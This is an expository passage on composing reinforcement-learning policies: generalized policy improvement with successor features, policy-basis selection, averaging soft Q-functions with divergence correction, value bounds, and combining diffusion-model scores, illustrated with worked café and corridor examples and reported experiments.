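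GPI can do better than every policy it uses. For example, suppose an agent walks down two streets and makes one stop on each. The first street has a bakery offering two loaves and a florist offering one bunch of flowers. On the second, the bakery offers one loaf and the florist two bunches. One stored policy always chooses bread and the other always chooses flowers. The new task values a loaf and a bunch equally, so w = (1, 1), and there is no discounting. The successor features on the first street are as follows.

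| First stop | Then the bread policy | Then the flower policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | (3, 0), worth 3 | (2, 2), worth 4 |
| Florist | (1, 1), worth 2 | (0, 3), worth 3 |

The highest value is 4, so the agent stops at the bakery. On the second street it stops at the florist and earns a total of 4. Each stored policy would have earned 3.

### The compromise that no stored policy seeks

In this example, GPI is optimal for the task that combines both goals, but only because one of the stored policies makes the best choice on each street. In the café problem from the beginning, the scores are (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (7, 7) for C. C is the best place for both goals together, but neither stored policy chooses it.

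Suppose one road leads from home straight to A, another straight to B, and a third to a square from which the agent can walk to any of the three cafés. The discount factor is 0.9. From both home and the square, the stored coffee policy goes to A and the stored quiet policy goes to B. With w = (1, 1), walking straight to A or B is worth 10, while walking to the square and then following either stored policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. GPI therefore goes straight to A or B and earns 10, even though walking through the square to C is worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6.

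If the agent started in the square, GPI would choose C at once, because it considers every possible next action. From home, C is two decisions away, and both stored policies would make the wrong second decision.

Barreto and colleagues bound how much GPI can lose in this way. If each stored policy π_j is optimal for weights w_j, then

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ≤ 2/(1−γ) × ( φ_max min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

where φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector. The same bound applies to the values of states. To derive it, let δ be the largest difference between the rewards of the old and new tasks in a single step. A policy that is optimal for the old task then loses at most 2δ/(1−γ) on the new one, δ is at most φ_max‖w − w_j‖, and GPI does at least as well as that policy.

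The bound confirms that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has already solved, but it can be very loose. In the café problem, φ_max is 10, the nearest stored task is at distance 1, and 2/(1−γ) is 20, so the bound allows a loss of 200, while the actual loss is 2.6.

*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025) used GPI's dependence on its stored policies to examine how people generalize. In the experiment, GPI over every policy that people had experienced in training predicts the same choices as planning with a full model of the task. GPI over only the policies that were optimal in training predicts different choices, so the researchers could distinguish people who reuse old solutions from people who evaluate every option from scratch.

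### From four rooms to first-person video

The 2016 paper tested the method on an agent moving through four rooms with twelve objects of three classes. Every 20,000 steps, Barreto and colleagues drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, for 250 tasks in all. The agent had to collect the good objects, avoid the bad ones and reach a goal worth 1. The average return with the paper's method was more than twice that with a method that reuses old policies without successor features. The return with that second method was about twice that with Q-learning from scratch.

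One version of the agent received exact features, and others learned approximate features from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks. The agents with learned features seemed to perform well sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this is because the learned features were nonzero almost everywhere and so gave the agent more to learn from at each step.

A second test used a simulated two-joint arm and twelve target positions. The features were the negative distances to the twelve targets, and the agent trained on only four of the targets. As it learned to reach one target, its performance also improved on the others, including the eight it never trained on.

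*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) removed the need to design features by using the rewards of the base tasks as features. Component j of ψ for policy i is then the value of policy i on task j. The paper also extended the bound to rewards that no weighting of the features can reproduce. For these rewards, the extra loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest error in the closest available approximation to the reward.

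The agent saw only 84×84 first-person images of a 3D room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Each task assigned a reward to each type of object, and the agent had one minute to collect them. It performed well on new tasks almost immediately because it only had to estimate four weights. Agents that learned each new task in full eventually matched or overtook it on some tasks. A version that started from GPI and then learned a specialized policy did best on almost all the tasks.

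In another run, the base tasks could only represent rewards that were equal for the third and fourth object types. The agent did somewhat worse on some tasks where those rewards differed, but the effect was generally small, much smaller than the worst case the bound allows.

The agent also did well on tasks with negative rewards, although all the rewards in its base tasks were positive. Barreto, Hou and colleagues studied a simpler case in *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates* (PNAS, 2020). On a 10×10 grid with ten objects, the agent learned one policy for collecting coffee and one for collecting food. When the task was to collect coffee and avoid food, GPI immediately gave a reasonable policy, even though the agent had never learned to avoid anything. Q-learning did far worse at first but eventually overtook it. As the theorem suggests, GPI is a good starting point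 that further learning can still improve on.

### Choosing which policies to store

An agent may be able to express every new task as a weighting of the base tasks' rewards and still lack useful policies for some of them. This can happen when all the objects in the base tasks have negative rewards, because the best policy in every base task is then to stand still. As Barreto and colleagues pointed out in 2018, GPI then has no useful behavior to combine when an object becomes valuable. They left open which policies an agent should learn.

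*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) answers this with the convex coverage set that Kuric and colleagues also use. GPI does at least as well as the best policy in the set, so it is optimal for every task whose feature weights are non-negative and sum to one.

There are infinitely many weightings w, so the agent must choose which tasks to solve. For a fixed starting point, each stored policy's value is a linear function of w, so the highest stored value is made of flat pieces that meet at corners. The optimal value is a convex function of w, so over each flat piece, its distance above the stored value is greatest at a corner. The agent therefore only has to check the corners. If it finds no improvement at any of them, the stored policies include an optimal one for every weighting from that starting point.

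In the café problem, starting from home, the task puts weight w on coffee and 1 − w on quiet. The two stored policies are worth 10w and 10(1 − w), so both are worth 5 at w = 0.5. Training on the task with that weight produces the route to C, with ψ = (6.3, 6.3) and a value of 6.3. The new corners are at w = 0.63 and w = 0.37. No policy is worth more than 6.3 at either corner, so the search ends with three policies, and GPI no longer misses C.

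When there are many corners, the algorithm of Alegre and colleagues starts with the one that has the largest possible improvement, estimated from the tasks it has already solved. In the café problem, no policy can earn more than 10 for coffee or 10 for quiet, so at w = 0.5 the optimal value is at most 10. This estimate affects only the order of the search. The result holds for random transitions and discounted rewards.

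In one test, a submarine on a 10×11 grid had to weigh the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. GPI reproduced every policy in the full coverage set with only three stored policies. On a version of the arm task with four targets, the algorithm solved the problem after five iterations, while competing methods had not matched it after three times as many. One competitor, which always trains on the task where its stored policies do worst, stopped improving too early.

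In 2022, Alver and Precup proposed a smaller set of policies, one for each feature. Each policy is optimal for a task that rewards its feature and penalizes all the others. According to Alegre and colleagues, the guarantee for this set requires deterministic transitions and no discounting, and the set performed poorly in their discounted four-room test.

The Option Keyboard, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2019, can work with fewer policies than a coverage set contains. A learned meta-policy ω chooses weights ω(s) in each state, and the agent acts by GPI as if these were the task's weights. The name comes from an analogy with a piano, in which the stored policies are the keys and each choice of weights is a chord.

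In the café problem, the Option Keyboard can reach C with only the two original policies. At home, the meta-policy chooses weights proportional to (−1, −1). With these weights, walking straight to a café appears to be worth −10 and walking to the square −9, so the agent goes to the square. There the meta-policy switches to (1, 1), and the agent goes to C. However, the meta-policy must first learn to choose these weights, whereas GPI needs no training on the new task.

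*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* adds a way to choose the stored policies. The algorithm starts with one policy and trains the meta-policy. It then checks the corner weights for tasks that the keyboard cannot solve optimally, learns a policy for one of them, and repeats until no such tasks remain. The resulting set can express an optimal policy for every linear task and some nonlinear ones. In the experiments, the algorithm did better than methods based on GPI, and its advantage grew with the number of features.

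A neural network can estimate successor features for tasks it has not trained on, but the estimates may be badly wrong. Constrained GPI, proposed by Kim, Park and Kim in 2022, keeps the values computed from these estimates between two bounds. The lower bound is the value of the best stored policy on the new task. If the new task is a positive weighting of solved tasks, the same weighting of their optimal values gives an upper bound, because no policy can exceed the optimal value on any of the solved tasks.

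### One representation for every reward

Later methods replace the list of stored policies with a single network. Borsa and colleagues did this in 2019 by making the successor features depend on a description of the goal as well as on the state, as Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe. In 2021, Touati and Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations, which also learn the features themselves from experience without rewards.

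The method learns two vector-valued functions, F and B, and a family of policies π_z, one for each vector z. It trains them so that F(s,a,z)·B(s') approximates how often π_z will visit s' after taking action a in state s. The visits are discounted and measured relative to how common s' is in the training data. The policies are

π_z(s) = argmax over a of F(s,a,z)·z

For a new reward r, the agent sets z to the average of r(s')B(s') over the training data. The product F(s,a,z)·z is then the sum over states of expected future visits times reward, which is the value of π_z on the new task. Since π_z always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. If the approximation were exact, π_z would be optimal for every reward, without stored policies or GPI.

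In practice the vectors have far fewer entries than there are states, so the approximation loses detail, and the agent may not be able to distinguish rewards that differ only in that detail. The method also has no set of stored policies whose values give a lower bound. By 2025, researchers at Meta had used it to control a simulated humanoid that could imitate recorded movements, reach given poses and pursue new rewards without further training.

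### Adding randomness to the objective

GPI does not need an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, but it still works with one. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, prove a version for agents that receive a bonus of τ times the entropy of their policy. If Qⁱ is the soft Q-function of the stored policy π_i on the new task, then the policy

π(a|s) ∝ exp( max_i Qⁱ(s,a) / τ )

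has soft values at least as high as those of every stored policy, in every state and for every action.

The earlier proof needs only one change. When the agent acts on Q_max, its expected value plus the entropy bonus is τ log Σ exp(Q_max(s,a)/τ). This is at least τ log Σ exp(Qⁱ(s,a)/τ), which is the most any policy could get from Qⁱ. It is therefore at least what π_i gets. With a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy π₀, the same steps work if every exponential is multiplied by π₀(a|s).

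To compute soft values on a new task, Hunt and colleagues add the future entropy bonus to every component of ψ. If the weights sum to one, ψ·w includes the bonus once. They call GPI pessimistic because it acts on a lower bound, whereas averaging soft Q-functions overestimates the value of a combined task.

### Compared with adding desirabilities

Both approaches require the tasks to share their dynamics, but otherwise their assumptions differ at almost every point.

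| | Adding desirabilities | Successor features with GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards or costs may differ | Only at the end | At every step |
| Random transitions | Only if the controller can change their odds at a KL cost | Any |
| Discounting | No | Yes |
| KL penalty | Required | Optional |
| Stored solutions | Must be optimal | Can be any policies |
| Stored for each solution | One number per state | d numbers per state and action |
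| Guarantee | Optimal | At least as good as each stored policy |

The five-position corridor shows that GPI, which has the weaker guarantee, can do worse than the exact controller when both methods apply. Suppose both exits are free, and the stored controllers are "exit left only" and "exit right only". From the middle, each has an expected cost of 0.693. The two desirability functions add up to 1 everywhere, so the exact controller leaves the random walk unchanged and has an expected cost of zero. The KL version of GPI has an expected cost of 0.085. Next to an exit, it compares leaving at once with returning to the middle and then following a single stored controller, which has an expected cost of 0.693. It therefore steps towards the exit with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and this unnecessary deviation from the random walk produces its cost.

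Summing desirability functions gives no general rule for tasks that add the rewards for two goals. For these tasks, successor features give the exact value of each stored policy, and GPI gives a policy at least as good as the best of them. This guarantee covers only the total reward, so a policy that switches between safe policies may be unsafe. Whether GPI finds the best compromise between the goals depends on the stored policies. A coverage set guarantees this only because it includes a policy already trained for that compromise.

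## Averaging soft Q-functions to satisfy several goals at once

GPI evaluates each stored policy on the combined task. A simpler method scores an action for each goal separately and averages the scores. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) used this method to give robots several goals at once in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They argue that robots usually need to satisfy all their goals together, rather than any one of them. A robot told to either reach a target or avoid an obstacle can satisfy the instruction by staying where it is. Useful tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it, require the arm to reach certain coordinates while avoiding obstacles. Ten skills can be combined in 1,023 ways, too many to train one by one.

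For two tasks, the combined reward at each step is the average r̄ = (r₁ + r₂)/2, and the method approximates the optimal soft Q-function by

Q̄(s,a) = (Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a))/2

The tasks share their dynamics, discount factor, temperature τ and reference policy π₀. Rewards may differ at every step, and transitions may be random. (Adding the rewards instead of averaging them leads to the same optimal policy if one also doubles the temperature.)

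The approximation is optimistic. Q₁ is the value of an action if the agent pursues the first goal from the next step on, and Q₂ is its value if the agent pursues the second, so their average counts the agent as doing both. In the café problem with the square, at zero temperature and with a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the square is worth 9 for coffee and 9 for quiet, so the average is 9. Walking straight to A or B has an average of only 5. The agent goes to the square and then to C, which has the highest average there. It earns 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, the best possible result, which GPI did not reach.

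But the agent expected 9, and it did well only because C was there. Suppose the square leads only to A and B, and C has its own road from home. The agent still goes to the square, which it values at 9, over C, which it values at 7. There it has to choose between coffee and quiet, so it gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

### Averaging Q-functions multiplies policies

Each component policy is proportional to π₀ exp(Q/τ). Averaging the exponents multiplies the square roots of the policies, so the combined policy is

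π̄(a|s) ∝ √( π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s) )

Suppose the first policy goes left, straight on or right with probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the second has these probabilities in reverse. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action and taking the square root gives 0.16, 0.32 and 0.16, which add up to 0.64. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The combined policy is most likely to go straight on, which is neither component's most likely action but has a moderate probability under both. An equal mixture of the two policies, as in an either-goal composition, would have probabilities of 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34.

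The sum of 0.64 measures how much the policies overlap. It would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they had no action in common. The Rényi divergence of order 1/2 turns this overlap into a distance:

D(π₁||π₂) = −2 log Σ √( π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s) )

In the example it is 0.89. Like the KL divergence, it is zero only for identical policies, but it treats the two policies symmetrically.

### How wrong the average can be

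The divergence enters through the soft value of a state. Substituting Q̄ into the log-sum-exp formula for that value gives

τ log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q̄(s,a)/τ) = (V₁(s) + V₂(s))/2 − (τ/2) D(s)

where D(s) is the divergence between the two policies in state s. The soft value of the average is therefore lower than the average of the soft values, by an amount that depends only on how much the policies disagree.

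Now apply one round of the soft Bellman equation for the combined task to Q̄. The rewards and the two values recombine into Q̄, and what remains is

Q̄(s,a) − γ E[ (τ/2) D(s') ]

The round can only lower the estimate. Further rounds can only lower it further, and they converge to the true optimum Q*, so Q* never exceeds Q̄. Haarnoja and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction:

Q̄(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) ≥ Q̄(s,a) − C(s,a)

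where C(s,a) = γ E[ (τ/2) D(s') + max over a' of C(s',a') ]

C has the form of an ordinary value function. It is the most discounted disagreement that an adversary could collect by steering the system through states where the two policies differ. (The published lemma has the full divergence in place of half of it. The proof gives half, so the stated bound is looser than necessary.)

A good estimate of the optimal value does not by itself guarantee a good policy, so the paper also bounds the regret, which is how much the combined policy loses compared with the optimal one:

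Q*(s,a) − Q^π̄(s,a) ≤ R(s,a), where R(s,a) = γ E[ C(s',a') + R(s',a') ]

Here a' comes from the combined policy, so the bound depends only on disagreement that can be reached from the states this policy visits. The bound sums C over future steps, and C is already such a sum, so the bound grows quickly. If τD/2 is 0.015 in every state and γ is 0.99, Q̄ is too high by at most 1.5, but the regret bound is 147. Haarnoja and colleagues say the bound is probably quite loose.

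They conclude that highly random policies are easier to combine because they overlap more. Deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical, but the error depends on τD/2, which can stay finite as the temperature goes to zero. It tends to the average of each goal's highest Q-value minus the highest averaged Q-value. At the square without C, that is 10 − 5 = 5. Averaging ordinary Q-functions therefore also has an error bound, although a worse one where the goals conflict.

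### The error in the corridor

In the corridor with positions 0 to 4, suppose the first task has final costs of 0 on the left and ln 2 on the right, and the second has the reverse. The average final cost is (ln 2)/2 at both exits, so the best controller doesn't change the random walk, and the expected cost from the middle is (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.347.

Each component task has a cost-to-go of −ln(3/4) = 0.288 in the middle, so averaging the two solutions also gives 0.288. Each component controller achieves this cost by biasing the walk towards its own free exit, and no controller can bias the walk towards both exits at once. If the two tasks were identical, their policies would be too, and the average would be exact.

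The estimate is 17% too low, but the resulting controller is nearly optimal. Only differences in the error between actions affect the policy. In the middle, the error is the same on both sides, so the controller steps left or right with equal probability, which is optimal. Next to an exit, it slightly underestimates the cost of going back, so it leaves with probability 0.485 instead of 0.5. Its total expected cost from the middle is 0.3475, about 0.3% above the optimum of 0.3466.

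Haarnoja and colleagues' bounds don't help in the corridor. Without discounting, the adversary could walk back and forth between the interior positions forever and accumulate unlimited disagreement.

### Pushing cylinders and stacking blocks

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder across a table. They trained policies to push the cylinder to a line at the left, middle or right of the table, or to a line at the bottom. A policy trained for the left line can leave the cylinder anywhere along that line, and the entropy bonus encourages the policy to use the whole line. A policy derived from the average of the "left" and "bottom" Q-functions should then push the cylinder to the corner where the two lines cross.

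The team compared three learning methods. Soft Q-learning produces stochastic policies, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) produces deterministic ones, and normalized advantage functions (NAF) restrict the Q-function to a quadratic in the action. The table shows the average final distance from the target.

| Target | Soft Q-learning, trained directly | Soft Q-learning, combined | DDPG, trained directly | DDPG, combined | NAF, trained directly | NAF, combined |
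|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom-middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Bottom-right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, the combined policy did at least as well as the one trained directly on the target. The differences for soft Q-learning are well within the reported spread, so they show only that combining did no visible harm. DDPG policies also combined well, although they are deterministic. These tasks are an easy case because pushing along one axis hardly interferes with pushing along the other.

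The combined policies needed no new data from the simulator. Soft Q-learning still required training a network to draw actions from the new policy, but this took orders of magnitude fewer steps than learning the task from scratch. Learning the combined task from scratch using only the stored data failed to converge in a reasonable time.

The second test used a real Sawyer robot arm with seven joints. One policy learned to press one Lego block onto another in under two hours of training, then succeeded in all 20 trials. A separate policy learned to avoid a fixed obstacle while moving towards the target block. The team then ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy brought the block close to the target but never stacked it. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three runs. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and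 stacked the blocks in all ten runs.

This result is striking for a physical robot, but ten runs are a small sample. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The goals were also unusually compatible, since the avoidance policy's reward already included moving towards the target. The regret bound applies to total reward, so it does not rule out collisions.

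### Slightly wrong components

The bounds assume that the component policies are optimal, but learned networks never quite are. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) proves that combining nearly optimal components does not always give a nearly optimal combination, even for a single choice among three responses.

The proof uses a response that both components rarely choose but that is the best compromise. Suppose the first component chooses the three responses with probabilities of about 0.99, 0.000001 and 0.01, and the second component has the first two probabilities swapped. The square roots of the products are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01, so the combined policy chooses the third response 83% of the time. Suppose training was slightly off, and both components should have given the third response a probability of 0.0001. The correct combination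 would then choose it only 5% of the time. At τ = 1, the error lowers each component's objective by only 0.04, but it lowers the combined policy's objective by 2.1.

According to the theorem, no rule that uses only the component policies, their weights, the reference policy and the temperature can avoid this problem. Even with unlimited samples from the components, a small regret in every component does not limit the regret of the combination. The construction uses increasingly large rewards, so the theorem does not settle whether a cap on rewards, or a minimum probability for every response, would restore a guarantee.

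With exact components, by contrast, averaging gives an optimal policy when the task is a single choice. There are no later steps whose value Q̄ could overestimate, so Q̄ is the average reward. *PoEM* (2026) applies this kind of composition to models trained from the same reference model on different rewards. It predicts the policy that further training on a linear combination of those rewards would produce, and checks whether the existing policies cover the new reward.

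### Learning the missing term

In problems with many steps, one can remove the optimism by learning how large it is. Hunt and colleagues call their method divergence correction. For a task with reward b r₁ + (1−b) r₂, where b is between 0 and 1, they prove that

Q*(s,a) = b Q₁(s,a) + (1−b) Q₂(s,a) − C_b(s,a)

where C_b is the solution of

C_b(s,a) = −τγ E[ log Σ π₁(a'|s')^b π₂(a'|s')^(1−b) exp(−C_b(s',a')/τ) ]

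The expectation is over the next state s', and the sum is over the actions a' available in s'. Without the exponential, the formula would give only the disagreement at the next step. The exponential includes all later disagreement, with less weight on actions that lead to a lot of it. The formula gives the exact error rather than a worst case because the agent chooses the actions and can steer away from disagreement, whereas Haarnoja and colleagues' bound assumes an adversary that looks for it.

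In the corridor, the missing cost is 0.045 next to an exit and 0.059 in the middle. The 0.059 is the sum of 0.014 for the disagreement in the middle and 0.045 for what follows. Adding it to the average of 0.288 gives the true cost of 0.347.

The correction restores the optimum in any environment, random or not, but the agent has to learn the correction. It depends on the state, the action and the weight b, so Hunt and colleagues train a network that takes all three as inputs. They need one network for every pair of policies, so ten tasks require 45. Each update also requires estimating an integral over actions that involves both policies. The theorem extends to more than two tasks at a time, but the correction then becomes harder to estimate, and they suggest that GPI may be more practical.

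However, the agent can learn the correction from experience it has already collected, without trying the new task. It also doesn't need to know what reward each experience would have earned in the other tasks. GPI with successor features needs this information, and so does training a single Q-function that takes b as an input.

Hunt and colleagues also tested a simpler version that learns the correction only for b = 1/2 and multiplies it by 4b(1−b) for other weights. This would be exact if both policies were Gaussian with the same variance and the correction did not depend on the action. Neither is generally true, but it worked almost as well as the full method on every task except a simple point-mass task. Using the GPI value as a lower limit on the estimate fixed the problem there.

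### Tasks that defeat both averaging and GPI

Hunt and colleagues show on an 8×8 grid that averaging and GPI fail in different situations. When one task rewards going left and the other rewards going up, averaging does well because moving diagonally serves both, but GPI does not consistently take advantage of this. When one task rewards going left and the other rewards going right, GPI does well by picking one direction, while the averaged policy does not commit to either.

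In what the paper calls "tricky" tasks, the best compromise is somewhere neither component policy goes. One kind of location gives a reward of 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another gives the reverse, and a third gives 0.75 in both. If both tasks count equally, the third kind is worth 0.75 and the others only 0.5. But a policy trained on a single task goes to the location worth 1 in that task.

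On the grid, the locations that reward only one task are together in one corner, and those that reward both are in the opposite corner. Both stored policies head for the first corner, so GPI has no policy that goes to the other. Averaging fails because the policies agree for most of the way and separate only when the agent has reached the wrong corner. Divergence correction accounts for that later disagreement from the start and sends the agent to the shared rewards.

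The same problem appeared when the agent controlled the joint torques of a simulated manipulator. With averaging or GPI, the manipulator's finger mostly went to one of the two targets rewarded in only one task. With divergence correction, it went to the shared target, as it did with the Q-function trained on all values of b.

The results for walking and jumping bodies were less clear. A simulated ant with eight controlled joints almost always reached the shared target with either divergence correction or GPI. It failed again with averaging, and also with the Q-function trained on all values of b, which Hunt and colleagues found harder to learn. A jumping ball reached the shared target with every method except averaging. Hunt and colleagues also note that GPI's performance depends noticeably on the temperature, so GPI does not fail on these tasks in every setting.

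In the last test, the ant had two separate targets and no shared one. The averaged policy often left it standing between them, where it received no reward, while GPI and divergence correction worked well. Divergence correction was the only method that did well in every test, but unlike averaging and GPI, it has to learn a separate function of the weight b beforehand.

### Correcting for any change of reward

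The missing term is itself the solution of a control problem. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for any change of reward. If an agent has solved a task with reward r and now faces a reward r̃, then

Q̃* = Q* + K*

where K* is the optimal soft Q-function for the reward r̃ − r, with the old optimal policy as the reference policy. The agent can keep its old solution and learn only the difference. The paper gives a similar formula for arbitrary combinations of several solved tasks, which extends Hunt and colleagues' result beyond weighted averages. As with divergence correction, the agent can learn the difference from old experience once it has relabelled the rewards.

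The result also makes it possible to add a goal to a policy whose original reward is unknown. The old reward does not appear in the problem for K*, apart from its effect on the old policy, if the new reward is r plus an additional term. Li and colleagues used this in 2024 in a method called residual Q-learning, which treats the logarithm of the old policy's probabilities as a reward. For an optimal policy with an entropy bonus,

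τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

The two value terms largely cancel along a trajectory and do not affect which policy is best, so the log-probability can stand in for the unknown reward. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) applies this idea to continuous control, and *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) applies it to policy-gradient training. Both point out that the old policy may come from imitating demonstrations, in which case nobody wrote down a reward. The derivation assumes that policy is optimal for some reward, so the new policy inherits any mistakes in the demonstrations as if they were preferences.

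### Bounds for other combinations

An agent without time to learn a correction can still use the stored values to bound the optimal values for the combined goal. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* derives such bounds for many ways of combining rewards, in problems with random transitions, discounting and rewards at every step. The bounds hold with or without a KL penalty.

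| Combination | Reward at each step | Limit on the optimal Q-function |
|---|---|---|
| Or | Highest of the r_k | At least the highest Q_k |
| And | Lowest of the r_k | At most the lowest Q_k |
| Not | −r | At least −Q |
| Weighted average | Σ w_k r_k | At most Σ w_k Q_k |

Without a KL penalty, each row has a short explanation. For "or", any stored policy earns at least its old reward at every step. For "and", no policy can earn more than it would in any one of the tasks. For "not", the agent can follow the old optimal policy and earn the negative of that policy's old return. The limit for the weighted average is the optimism that Haarnoja and colleagues found.

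"And" here means taking the lowest reward at every step, whereas in the Boolean task algebra it applies only to the state in which an episode ends. This requirement is strict, because an agent that collects coffee in one step and mail in the next gets nothing for either if each step rewards only one of them.

The table gives only one side of each bound, which follows directly from the stored values. The other side contains an error term that the agent has to compute or learn. Let f be the rule that combines the rewards, such as taking their maximum, and apply it to the stored Q-functions as well. For "or" and "not", the result is at most the true optimum, and the gap is no larger than the optimal value of an ordinary task with reward

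f(r) + γ E[V_f(s')] − f(Q)

where V_f is the state value that follows from f(Q). This reward is the amount by which f(Q) violates the Bellman equation in a single step. For "and" and averages, its sign is reversed. If it never exceeds δ, the gap is at most δ/(1−γ). The paper also bounds the regret of the policy that acts on f(Q), in much the same way as Haarnoja and colleagues.

The combined policy can be good even when the bound is loose. In tests on small mazes with a KL penalty, the combined policy was closest to the optimal one when transitions were extremely random. The agent then has so little control over where it goes that both policies stay near the reference policy. In another test, the researchers averaged pairs of randomly generated reward functions on empty grids. The bound was accurate when few states had rewards and least accurate when an intermediate proportion did.

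### Using the bounds during training

The bounds can also speed up learning. An estimated Q-value outside the bounds must be wrong, so the agent can clip it to the nearest bound. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a 6×6 maze. The agent had already solved one task with rewards along the left side and another with rewards along the bottom, then learned their "or" combination with a neural network. It learned faster with clipping. Adding a penalty for bound violations to the training loss eliminated violations soonest.

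Another version clipped the values only during evaluation. It scored well even though its underlying estimates remained wrong, because following either of the old policies is enough to do well on this task. The experiment used deterministic transitions and no KL penalty, so it did not test the bounds for "and" or for random transitions.

Later work removes the need to learn one side of the bound. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, prove that any estimate Q, however bad, gives limits on both sides. Let V be the soft state value computed from Q, and let Δ(s,a) = r + γE[V(s')] − Q(s,a) be the amount by which the estimate violates the soft Bellman equation. Then

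r + γ( E[V(s')] + min Δ/(1−γ) ) ≤ Q*(s,a) ≤ r + γ( E[V(s')] + max Δ/(1−γ) )

When Q is the average of two soft Q-functions, Δ is minus the expected disagreement at the next step, so it is never positive. The upper limit then confirms that the average is too high. The lower limit depends on the largest disagreement in the environment, and the agent can calculate this maximum without learning a correction. In a large or continuous environment, the agent cannot check every state, so it has to estimate the maximum from a sample. The limits then hold only with high probability, and only if the functions involved are smooth enough.

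Adamczyk and colleagues also prove that the clipped updates still converge to the optimal Q-function. Clipping consistently sped up learning in mazes of different sizes and with different amounts of randomness. An earlier version, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023), reports faster and more stable training on MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. The agent in these experiments computed the limits from its own current estimates, not from a combination of solved tasks, so the experiments do not measure how much an averaged Q-function would help as a starting point.

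## Adding scores and energies in diffusion and energy-based models

Averaging soft Q-functions multiplies policies, and the result is exact when the task is a single choice. Diffusion models, a leading kind of image generator, work in many small steps, so combining them introduces the errors of combining controllers over time, even though only the finished image matters. Some robots use diffusion models to choose their movements, so these errors affect them too.

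### Energies and scores

An energy-based model assigns an energy E(x) to every point x, which may be an image or a planned movement. The probability density of x is proportional to exp(−E(x)), so low energy means high probability. The constant that would make the density integrate to one is usually impossible to compute, but samplers can do without it. Langevin dynamics, for example, repeatedly moves a small step downhill in energy and adds some noise:

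x ← x − (λ/2)∇E(x) + Gaussian noise of variance λ

After many small steps, the samples follow the model's distribution. Adding two energies multiplies the two densities, because exp(−E₁ − E₂) = exp(−E₁) exp(−E₂). A point is likely under the product only if it is reasonably likely under both models, so adding energies is the generative counterpart of combining controllers to satisfy both goals.

A diffusion model learns the slope of the log density instead of the energy. Training gradually adds Gaussian noise to each example until nothing of the example remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. Up to a scale factor, this prediction is minus the score, ∇log p_t(x), where p_t is the density of the examples at noise level t. To generate a new example, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows the scores back to noise level zero. Since the score is minus the gradient of an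 energy, it seems natural to add scores where we would add energies.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, did this for images that must show several concepts c₁, …, c_n at once. Their combined score is

s(x) + Σ w_i [ s(x|c_i) − s(x) ]

where s(x) is the score without any concept and the weights w_i set the strength of each one. Subtracting s(x) prevents the model's general knowledge of images from counting n times. The formula assumes that the concepts are independent once the image is known. Reversing the sign of a term steers the image away from a concept, which gives a form of "not".

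One test used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. Each training image had one to five objects and a label giving the position of one of them. When one position was requested, 86% of the generated images had an object there. With two positions, 59% had objects in both, and with three, 31% had objects in all three. The best earlier method, an energy-based model, scored 71%, 28% and 7%. The improvement was large, but the success rate for three positions would have been about 65% if the only errors had been independent mistakes in placing single objects.

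Relations such as "a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder" were harder. Only 2.8% of images satisfied three relations, fewer than with the energy-based model, although the images looked more realistic. Liu and colleagues also had little success combining models trained on different datasets.

### Two Gaussians

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) traced many of these failures to the sampler. At noise level t, the sampler needs the score of the distribution obtained by multiplying the two densities and then adding noise. The summed score belongs to a different distribution, in which noise is added to each density before they are multiplied.

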